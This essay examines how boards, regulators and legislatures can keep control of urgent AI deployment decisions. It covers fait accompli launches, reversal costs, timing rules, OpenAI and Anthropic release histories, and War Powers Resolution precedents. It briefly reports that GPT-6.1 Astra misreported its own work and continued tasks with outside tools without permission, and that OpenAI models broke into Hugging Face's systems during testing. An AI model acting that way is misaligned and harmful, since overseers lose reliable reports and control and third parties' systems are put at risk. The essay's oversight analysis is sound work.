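# How boards, regulators and the public can keep control of urgent AI deployment decisions

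## Why overseers lose power once a system has been launched

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it to use, whether inside the company that built it, with selected users or in public. A small number of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable systems, and their managers can usually start a deployment without anyone else's approval. Boards of directors, regulators, legislatures and, through them, the public have the right to refuse a deployment, but this right is most useful before launch. Afterwards, customers rely on the system, contracts depend on it, outsiders may have copies, and anyone who wants to stop it has to deal with the disruption. Managers who expect a refusal can therefore get around it by launching first, or by announcing a deadline too short for anyone to refuse in time.

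Governments have the same problem. In both companies and governments, *insiders* are the people who can start an action themselves (a company's management, a president or an agency head), and *overseers* are the body entitled to approve, refuse or end the action.

### Who decides, and at what stage

A company's management normally decides whether to launch a system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a designee makes the final go/no-go decision. The same leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Leadership can decide without the group's recommendation, and the policy says the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting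 this policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The board committee has since gained a stronger position on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out promises the state extracted when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm in October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee sits under the nonprofit that controls the company. It is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four. Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard it presses the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by the chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The group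 also points out that the members serve part-time and that it found no public sign of staff dedicated to supporting them.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's February 2026 safety policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report only when the decision to proceed is based partly on how little the model adds to existing risks. The trust is a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. Anthropic has since authorised it to request outside review of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

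Legislatures rarely rule on a single release. They set the conditions for lawful releases and leave enforcement to a regulator. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties have so far applied mainly once a model is released outside the company, and governments and the public can see little of what happens before then. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European Union law, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

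OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A company's own staff may therefore depend on a system well before any outside overseer has a formal opportunity to examine it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a spectrum of external deployment. At one end, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and customers send requests to it. In the middle, selected researchers or approved users get access. At the far end, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. A developer can also use a staged release, opening access gradually and watching what happens at each step.

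Overseers can do much less at the last stage, once a model's weights are available to download. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these among the controls a developer loses over each copy once someone has downloaded the weights. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all the copies.

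### How acting first defeats a refusal

A *fait accompli* is an action that insiders take before overseers can decide, so that the overseers must either accept it or undo it. The *reversal cost* is the extra burden overseers bear by undoing the action instead of refusing it beforehand. For a hosted AI service, this might include compensation for broken contracts, the loss of work that customers have built on the system, and a legal or political fight with people who have come to like it.

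Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company wants to launch a system that would bring a benefit of 60 to the people the overseers act for. Its expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 100. Overseers who decide before the launch refuse, because approval would mean a net loss of 40 and refusal would mean no loss. Now suppose the company launches first, and reversing the launch would cause a loss of 50. The overseers tolerate the system, because withdrawing it would mean a loss of 50 and leaving it in place means a loss of 40. On these figures they are right to, although the system and their opinion of it are the same as they would have been before the launch.

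Suppose instead that the company releases the system in stages, starting with a few users, and that this reduces the loss from reversing the launch to 20. The overseers now lose less by withdrawing the system than by leaving it in place, 20 against 40, so they withdraw it. They still end up 20 worse off than if the company had asked them first. Staged release therefore limits what a company can achieve by launching without asking, but it doesn't replace a decision made before launch.

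Write *B* for the benefit, *H* for the expected harm and *R* for the reversal cost. Beforehand, overseers refuse whenever *H* − *B* is greater than zero. After the launch they undo it only if *H* − *B* is greater than *R*. Launching early therefore pays insiders whenever

0 < *H* − *B* < *R*.

If harm minus benefit is below zero, the overseers would have agreed to the launch anyway, so insiders gain only time by going first. If it is above the reversal cost, *R*, the overseers reverse the launch and the insiders are left with a withdrawn product. If it is between zero and *R*, insiders can push through a launch that the overseers would have rejected. This range runs from 0 to 50 in the first version of the example and from 0 to 20 in the second. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the launch can't be fully reversed at any price, so the range has no upper limit. Insiders who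 understand this also have a reason to raise *R*, for instance by building the new system into other products before the board next meets.

This arithmetic leaves out factors that can strengthen or weaken the overseers' position. Overseers who expect to deal with the same insiders again may accept a loss of 50 from withdrawing the system, rather than 40 from tolerating it, to show that launching early does not work. They can also leave the system running and punish the people who launched it. This does not reduce the loss from reversing the launch, but it makes another attempt less attractive. However, if the harm comes early and the benefit late, overseers who take months to decide will find that much of the damage has already happened and withdrawal would prevent little of the rest, which makes tolerating the system look even better.

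The example also leaves out two points in the insiders' favour. A launch sometimes shows that the harm is smaller than the overseers feared, which means that refusing would have been a mistake. And people who would benefit from a good system lose out every week it goes unused. Both are reasonable arguments for speed, and a procedure that ignores them will be abandoned in the first real emergency.

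Political scientists have long studied this advantage in presidents. In *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, Moe and Howell base a theory of the modern US presidency on the president's capacity to act alone and so, in effect, to make law. They think Congress and the courts are unlikely to stop this. But *Why doesn´t Congress preempt the president´s unilateral policies?* notes that in many notable cases the president acted only after Congress had had its chance to legislate, and that members of Congress have sometimes granted a power because they expected the president to use it regardless. Overseers can thus give way before anyone has acted, because they expect to be bypassed. A board that approves a doubtful release to keep some say over its terms would be in the same position.

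### Where the time pressure comes from

Insiders who want a quick answer can usually point to a reason for haste, and the reasons differ in who controls them.

Management alone is responsible for late notice. It knows for months that a launch is coming but tells the board only a few days before. Nothing outside the company requires the hurry, and a rule about when notice is due can remove it. The California memorandum requires at least 21 days' written notice to the attorney general of certain corporate changes, such as a change of control, but sets no deadline for notice of a model launch.

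An outside deadline comes from someone else, such as a rival about to release a similar system, an attacker already at work, or a legislature that has fixed a date. If the deadline is genuine, waiting has a real downside, but such deadlines are also easy to claim. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report that it dropped this commitment on the grounds that a developer that slows down alone falls behind less responsible ones. They consider this problem real. But a deadline based on competition never passes, because there is always another rival, and overseers who accept it once without evidence will have trouble refusing it the next time.

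Commitments already made to customers or investors are the least visible form of pressure, because they increase the losses from refusing before any launch takes place. In the earlier example, the company might have promised a customer delivery on a fixed date, with losses of 45 to the overseers' side if it fails to deliver. Overseers who vote the day before the launch would then compare 40 with 45 and approve. Voting in advance, as the rules require, would not help them, because the contract would already have made refusing worse than approving. Part of the California memorandum addresses pressure from investors by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It is unclear whether directors can ignore a launch date that the markets are waiting for.

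A single launch can involve all these pressures, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, thirty days' notice is of little use if management signed the contracts sixty days earlier.

### What a procedure has to settle

Timing rules are an old way to restrain people who act on behalf of others but may serve themselves. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that legislatures should use them both to curb that conflict of interest and to correct poor deliberation. For a decision to deploy, the rules begin with a trigger, the legally defined event that brings the action under oversight, such as the first internal use or the first outside customer. Next comes notice, which protects little unless it is followed by a waiting period, a fixed time during which insiders may not act. A default determines what happens if the overseers do nothing.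 An emergency exception lets insiders act sooner if they meet certain conditions. An expiry rule ends a permission on a set date unless overseers renew it, and a power to stop determines who can halt a running system and how.

The default determines which side has to assemble a majority. Under an *approval rule*, the action may not start, or must stop, unless overseers vote for it. Under a *disapproval rule*, it goes ahead unless they vote against it. The same people with the same opinions can therefore produce opposite results. If a committee of four needs a majority to act and splits evenly, the system is launched under a disapproval rule but not under an approval rule. Absence, confusion and lack of time have the same effect as a tied vote. Insiders who want to avoid a veto therefore gain much more from giving late notice under a disapproval rule. Under an approval rule, they have every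 reason to inform overseers early and fully, because the action can't start or continue without a vote in favor.

An approval rule has a price too, since timid or overworked overseers can block a good system simply by never getting round to it.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has an approval rule or a disapproval rule. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 amounts to a disapproval rule, because the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. The phrase "effective approval right" in the later memorandum suggests an approval rule, while the committee's power to halt a release would fit either. As Not For Private Gain complains, OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right or said how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the committee must vote before every major release or may only step in when it has a concern. Williams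 and Freund suggest a plainer rule for Anthropic, under which the board must sign off before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They expect this to be a relatively small burden.

AI companies have had rules like these for a few years at most, too short a time to learn which ones hold against determined insiders. Legislatures have a much longer record of trying to restrain executives who can act faster than an assembly can meet and vote. They have passed war powers laws (the best known is the War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed in 1973), statutes on emergency powers, and *sunset provisions*, which end a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Executives with strong motives and good lawyers have been testing those restraints ever since. The comparison is imperfect because a board can dismiss a chief executive, whereas Congress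 can't dismiss a president at will and the president can veto its bills. A restraint that failed against presidents might therefore still work in a company. Merger control and the review of new medicines offer better evidence on waiting periods and prior approval, because there the regulator can usually decide before the action takes place.

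## Checking whether an AI deployment is really urgent

Insiders who want a quick decision will usually have a reason for the deadline, and overseers rarely have time to investigate it before they vote. They can still ask who set the deadline, who would lose what from each week of delay, whether a smaller release would meet the need, and when the insiders first knew about the deadline.

### Weighing the answers

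A deadline deserves most weight when the company can't move it, as when it must respond to an attack that is already under way. A company can move a launch date that its chief executive chose, although contracts may already depend on it. Some deadlines are only partly the company's choice. For example, a company may decide to unveil a product at a conference whose organisers won't change the date. Overseers should ask for the earliest document that mentions the deadline, and ask what would happen the day after if the company missed it.

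They can then compare the loss from waiting with the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would do harm of 300 if the company launched without finding it. A three-week review would find such a flaw two times in three, and the company could then repair it. The review is therefore worth 0.1 × 2/3 × 300, or 20. If each week of delay loses 4, the three weeks lose 12 and waiting is worthwhile. If each week loses 10, they lose 30, and the overseers should let the launch go ahead. In general, waiting pays when

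*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *w*,

where *p* is the probability of a flaw, *d* the chance that the review finds it, *L* the harm it would do, *c* the weekly loss from delay and *w* the number of weeks. (The formula leaves out the time that a repair would take.)

A shortened review can be worse than either a full review or none. Suppose that insiders in the first version of the example persuade the overseers to accept a one-week review, in which testers would find the flaw only one time in ten. The review now saves 3 and loses 4. A three-week review would have been better, and even no review would have been slightly better. Some tests lose little by being hurried, so overseers should ask the testers what they would drop from a shorter review.

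Most of the numbers come from insiders, who have reason to overstate the weekly loss from delay and understate the chance of a flaw. The loss is easier to check than the chance of a flaw, because overseers can ask who would suffer it and whether they act for those people. Lost sales matter to shareholders, but under the California memorandum OpenAI's directors should give lost sales no weight on safety questions unless they also harm the company's mission.

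A smaller release can change the result. In the version of the example where delay loses 10 a week, the company might preserve three-quarters of the benefit by serving the neediest users immediately. The weekly loss then falls to 2.5, so the three-week review loses 7.5 instead of 30 and is worth doing. The early users still run some of the risk, so the overseers must include that in the calculation.

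When management leaves overseers short of time by notifying them late, a delay would still harm the people who need the launch. Overseers may therefore have to allow the launch and penalize the late notice separately, for instance by cutting managers' pay or dismissing them. If they never do, managers will learn that they can get a launch approved by giving late notice.

### Releases from 2022 to 2025

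If OpenAI's board was not told about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, as former director Helen Toner says, managers did not have to claim to the board that the launch was urgent. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told a podcast in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she also accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of withholding information from the board for years. Toner is a party to the dispute, as she was one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023. The managers may also not have meant to hide the launch. Bloomberg described it as relatively quiet, and they may have thought it too minor to report. ChatGPT then set off a worldwide rush into generative AI, so in that case their judgment would have been a poor guide to what the board needed to know.

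Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India the same year through its Bing search engine. The two companies had created a joint safety board to review systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without its clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, according to a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam. One OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Windows Central adds that Altman had been present and did not share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. It is unclear how much Altman knew, since Madhyamam's summary also says that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time.

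The India test probably did little damage. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports court testimony from Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, that the model did not pose a huge risk. She objected because she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Probably no one would have lost anything if Microsoft had waited for the safety board.

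A deadline shaped the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report from that July, republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the company's new Preparedness Framework.

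The people responsible for the tests had anticipated the problem. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that in April he went to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

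OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", that it had held back some multimedia features at first, and that it would allow more time in future. The team member called the week sufficient but "squeezed", and said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Staff had expected the model to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that it was dangerous. The fallback was also sensible, because it let the company keep its date without having to launch the model regardless of what the testers found. But the advisers whose judgment was supposed to matter learned only that they would have to hurry, and moving the date does not seem to have been an option.

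In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes get less than a week, and attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which came out within days of the story.

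That reply has some merit. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. A test that a computer runs overnight doesn't need a month, and OpenAI also notes that it can now improve models without a major new training run, which may leave less to re-examine. A shorter testing period therefore doesn't by itself show that testing got worse. But it does limit tests that depend on people, such as comparing how far amateurs get towards a weapon with and without a model's help. One tester told the Financial Times that the new pace was reckless.

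### Releases in 2026

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. OpenAI first gave a preview to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess what the model could do, then opened it to the public on July 9, about two weeks after news of the request. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier government directive to Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their hacking abilities. The timing of the GPT-5.6 release suggests that even a company in a race can bear a short delay for an outside assessment.

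OpenAI itself slowed its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August it disclosed that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, and said it was adding safeguards before release. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment. It also began monitoring Astra's activity, which required roughly 20% extra computing. Companies seldom publish figures like these, and overseers elsewhere could use them to check claims that precautions would take too much time or computing.

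The end of the process was much faster. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It said a broad release was coming soon but declined to give a date (Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The release came on September 3 (Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Outsiders had two days to question the rating or the safeguards, though they had known since August that the rating was likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. But the card is dated the day of the launch, which was too late for the public to use it to oppose the decision.

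Later that month OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its researchers had found that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for such reasons. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

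OpenAI dropped its launch date even though its rivals were as active that September as in any other month. This is good evidence that an AI launch date is a choice, even when competition is fierce. But conditions made the decision unusually easy. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they missed out only on the new model's improvements. A summer of incidents had put the whole industry under pressure, and Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the president. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a flawed model if it had no adequate predecessor on sale and faced no outside scrutiny.

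The decision also began with people inside the company, and most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o tests came from insiders too. A board that hears only from management is unlikely to find out when a problem first came up. In November 2026 OpenAI started a trial that could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees. Assessors who are already working there when someone proposes a launch date can start work early and later report how long insiders had known about it.

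### Clauses that relax safeguards because of rivals

Competition is the most common reason for haste, and two leading companies have written it into their safety policies. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

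This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the August rewrite to Astra's hacking abilities and another model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework on September 1, and the company's safety announcements between October 7 and November 9 include no replacement.

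The clause applies only after a rival "releases" a system, so a rumour that a competitor will launch next week does not satisfy it. It rests on a reasonable argument that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once the public can get it elsewhere. But this holds only if the rival's system is about as capable and as easy to misuse, which a company in a hurry is badly placed to judge. None of the four conditions gives the board committee a vote or makes the company wait between announcing a change and acting on it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

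Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, reaches a similar position in a different way. It lists the precautions the company plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and a more demanding set that the company recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the more demanding set. It also commits to staying in line with those recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

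The two policies have different defaults when nobody can tell how careful rival developers are being. OpenAI's stricter requirements stay in place, because the company has to confirm a change before relaxing them. Anthropic's stricter recommendations remain non-binding, because its commitment applies only if the company is confident about its rivals' precautions. Developers reveal little about their precautions, so this uncertainty will be normal.

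Anthropic defends this with the argument it gave for dropping its promise to pause, and adds that careful developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research. In its statement in Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* concluded that the company would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

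The argument has force against a permanent, one-sided pause but is much weaker as a reason to skip a three-week review, since few developers would lose their place in the field in that time. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". An overseer who hears the argument used to support a particular launch date should ask for the rival product's name and release date, and for an estimate of what being a few weeks behind it would change.

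### When speed is worth the risk

Slow decisions also harm people, who are usually harder to identify than the victims of a bad launch. If a system for reading hospital scans would catch two cancers a week that doctors now miss, ten weeks of review would mean twenty late diagnoses. None of those patients would learn that the system had been ready, and no lawsuit or headline would follow, so overseers who worry mainly about blame will wait too long.

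Software security currently offers the clearest cases of real urgency in AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no repair exists. Fried reports that during testing, Astra found two zero-days and combined them into an attack. OpenAI said it was in the process of telling the software's maintainers. Any delay gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. But the maintainers urgently needed a description of the two flaws, which OpenAI could send them without releasing Astra to anyone.

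OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which advanced AI can give those who protect computer systems an advantage. Hostile groups will eventually have equally capable models. Defenders who get good tools first can find and repair weaknesses before then, and a careful developer that delays leaves them less time to do so without slowing the attackers. The argument depends on how soon attackers will catch up and whether defenders can install repairs as fast as AI can find holes, not on the motives of OpenAI, which sells these tools. Organisations that take months to update their software would gain little from receiving the model a few weeks earlier.

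If the aim is to put defenders ahead, the argument also doesn't support giving everyone the same model on the same day, because defenders would gain no lead. OpenAI accepted this when it released Astra, giving the public a version with limited hacking abilities and a small group of testers the full set. That met the most pressing need without a full launch and left the company free to widen access later or stop.

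A restricted release also has disadvantages. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to secure their systems, and that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Whoever picks the testers also decides who gets protection first, and a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely to be chosen than a large bank. Limiting access to a few users does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests with reduced safeguards, before OpenAI had released them to any customer.

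The same approach would suit the hospital scans. A few hospitals could start at once, with a doctor checking every result, while the review continued for the rest. Some of the twenty late diagnoses would still happen, and overseers who choose to wait should be prepared to explain why the review justifies them.

### Signs that a claim of urgency is weak

Claims of urgency should raise suspicion when a company has made launch arrangements before it has test results. OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began, and an overseer in that position could ask what else the company had already booked, signed or announced. It is also suspicious when a company has spent a long time preparing for a short review. The GPT-4o team had been planning around the short testing schedule since April, so there had been time to propose a later date.

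Overseers should also be wary when they learn of a deployment from someone other than management, as Toner says the board did with ChatGPT and McCauley reportedly did with the India test. Managers who didn't mention the launch may have left out other things, so someone independent should check their estimate of the weekly loss.

Insiders sometimes say that a system is too harmless to be worth delaying. This may well be true, as it seems to have been in India, but a harmless system should pass its review quickly. Low risk is a reason to shorten the review, and overseers can do that without giving up their right to refuse.

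Citing competition in general, without naming a product or a date, deserves little weight as evidence of urgency. General competition was the reported reason for the 2025 testing cuts, and it would have applied equally to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withdrew anyway.

The clearest sign that a full launch isn't urgent is that the company justifies it by the needs of people a smaller launch would reach. After Astra, a company that says defenders or patients urgently need its AI should be able to explain why it can't serve them first and have everyone else wait for the review. If it can't, the deadline is probably for someone else's benefit.

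## Deciding what triggers oversight

Insiders who cannot show that a launch is urgent can instead argue that it doesn't trigger the oversight rules. Every other safeguard depends on the trigger, so without it no notice is due, no waiting period begins and the overseers have nothing to vote on. Insiders who dispute the trigger avoid the risk of being refused permission and don't have to openly break the law by ignoring a deadline. A lawyer can make the argument in a memo that the overseers may never see.

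The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, has the longest record of such disputes. A president who sends forces "into hostilities" without authorisation from Congress, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report this within 48 hours. The report starts a *clock*, normally of 60 days, after which the action must end unless Congress has approved it. The president must also report sending combat-equipped forces into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force already there, but these reports do not start the clock.

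### A deadline that depends on an undefined word

The Resolution does not define "hostilities", but the House committee that worked on it explained the term in a report, which the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* quotes. The committee replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new term somewhat broader. It meant to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

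Two years later, State Department and Pentagon lawyers gave Congress a much narrower reading, in which hostilities meant that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". A tense naval standoff would start the clock under the committee's reading but not under the lawyers'. The lawyers' reading also leaves room to argue that a drone strike on people who can't shoot back isn't an exchange of fire.

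Congress knew that the word was vague. *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011) quotes Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, who accepted in 1973 that the term was open to interpretation and added that "that decision would be for the President to make". Leaving the term vague was sensible because a fixed definition might miss new kinds of operation or force a withdrawal that nobody wanted. But Javits was letting the president decide when a law meant to restrain the president would apply.

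### Giving the action another name

In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign against the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, and President Obama reported it to Congress within 48 hours. NATO took command in early April. American forces moved into a supporting role but still carried out some airstrikes and drone attacks. Congress had not authorised the operation by May 20, the sixtieth day after Obama's report, but it continued.

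Koh, who was then the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before a Senate committee in June. He did not dispute that the law was constitutional. He argued that the operation fell short of hostilities because of four limits taken together:

- The mission was limited, because the United States was supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians under a UN mandate.
- American forces were in little danger, with no ground troops and no casualties.
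- There was little risk of escalation into a larger war.
- The military means were modest, consisting mostly of intelligence and refuelling.

Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of these had been absent. He also had precedents in Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where Americans had died in combat and earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule. He warned that a withdrawal would let Qadhafi attack civilians again. Several congressional leaders had agreed with the administration that month, including John Kerry, who chaired the committee.

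Other senators were unconvinced. Bob Corker called the argument "narrow" and "cute", according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011). Kerry's own committee later approved a text stating that the Libya operations were hostilities. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions within the executive branch, had taken the opposite view to Koh's. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, the administration also accepted that American forces had been in an "armed conflict" in Libya. That is hard to reconcile with the House committee's choice of "hostilities" as the broader term.

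Koh's four limits are reasonable to consider, but each is a matter of degree, and he set no threshold for any of them. The administration also assessed them itself. A later administration could therefore use the same argument and drop most of its conditions.

On September 2, 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration linked to drug traffickers. Two days later, the White House sent Congress its *Letter Informing Congress of Action Taken Consistent with the War Powers Resolution* (2025). The letter does not contain the word "hostilities", but McBrien (2025), in *Trump Offers First Legal Justification for Venezuela Boat Strike*, treated it as the report that the War Powers Resolution requires when forces enter hostilities. This is a fair inference because the boat was in international waters, so the clauses about sending or enlarging a force in a foreign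 country did not fit.

The sixtieth day was November 3. By then the strikes had killed 64 people, and a senior official said they did not rise to the level of hostilities, Roll Call (2025) reported. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel had told a group of lawmakers the same thing a few days earlier. An official said the law concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", according to *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn’t apply to cartel strikes*, a Washington Post report republished by the Daily Herald. Drones launched from ships were carrying out most of the strikes, and the ships were too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to endanger anyone on board.

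The law's wording gave the official some support. The law refers to the introduction of American forces into hostilities, and Koh had already read that phrase as a sign that Congress was mainly worried about the safety of those forces. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* replies that Congress wrote the law while fighting Nixon over the bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to leave out airstrikes. But bomber crews over Cambodia could be shot down, so the example is weaker evidence that the law covers drone strikes.

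Past practice is better evidence against the administration. In 1998, 2016, 2017 and 2018, presidents reported long-range strikes as hostilities, although American forces were in little danger. Those strikes ended too quickly for the 60-day limit to matter. Presidents have thus defined "hostilities" broadly when doing so had no consequences, but narrowed the definition when the deadline arrived.

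Measuring hostilities by the danger to American forces also means that the law covers fewer attacks as drones and missiles replace pilots, however many people those attacks kill. This definition may weaken other powers that rely on the same word. Congress has a fast-track procedure for votes to withdraw forces from "hostilities", and Just Security warns that a president could now claim such a vote has no effect on long-range strikes.

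### Dividing one campaign into many

A president can also admit that hostilities occurred but treat each exchange of fire as a separate event that ended within days. The next exchange starts a new 60-day period, so a campaign can last for years without reaching the 60-day limit.

The Reagan administration did this in the Persian Gulf during the "Tanker War" of 1987–88. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers that had switched to the American flag. Bridgeman counts six reports to Congress about clashes with Iran between September 1987 and July 1988 (*War Powers Resolution Reporting*, 2020). The last three fell outside the first 60 days, and each declared the incident closed or used similar words.

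The administration argued that isolated incidents and defensive reactions did not add up to hostilities. The clashes were indeed short, with gaps between them. But when the United States later defended its actions against Iran at the International Court of Justice, it asked the judges to look beyond the latest attack to a "recurring pattern of attacks", according to Just Security. If the clashes formed a pattern that helped justify force, the government could hardly treat them as unrelated when counting the days of hostilities.

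The first strikes on Islamic State in Iraq are a less clear case. President Obama reported targeted airstrikes on August 8, 2014, and sent five more reports by September 23. Just Security accepts that the early reports were a good-faith attempt to describe separate operations, such as relieving the siege of Mount Sinjar and protecting the Mosul Dam. But by September the strikes had become a continuing campaign, reported almost weekly. The last report announced a "comprehensive and sustained" strategy and claimed authority from a law Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks. That claim removed the pressure to stop in early October. Bridgeman leaves open whether the reports show that the Resolution kept Congress informed or that it drove the executive to stretch an older law.

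Between October 2023 and January 2024, the Biden administration filed a series of reports on strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. It had a better reason than Reagan did to treat the strikes as separate, because they were retaliation for attacks on American troops and the militias chose when to attack. But the opponents, places and purpose stayed the same, so an overseer trying to judge the whole conflict would have wanted to count the strikes together.

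The clock also needs a starting date. When American forces began striking the Houthis, another Iran-backed group, in Yemen in January 2024, the administration described the campaign as defensive action and not as hostilities, according to iNFOnews' *Middle East conflicts revive clash between the president and Congress*. In a letter that Senator Tim Kaine's office (2024) published, senators asked President Biden on what date forces had been "introduced into hostilities". Any date in his answer would have told Congress when the 60 days ran out. (In 2026 the Trump administration treated a ceasefire as the end of hostilities with Iran, then told Congress in July that military action had restarted, as CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026) reported.)

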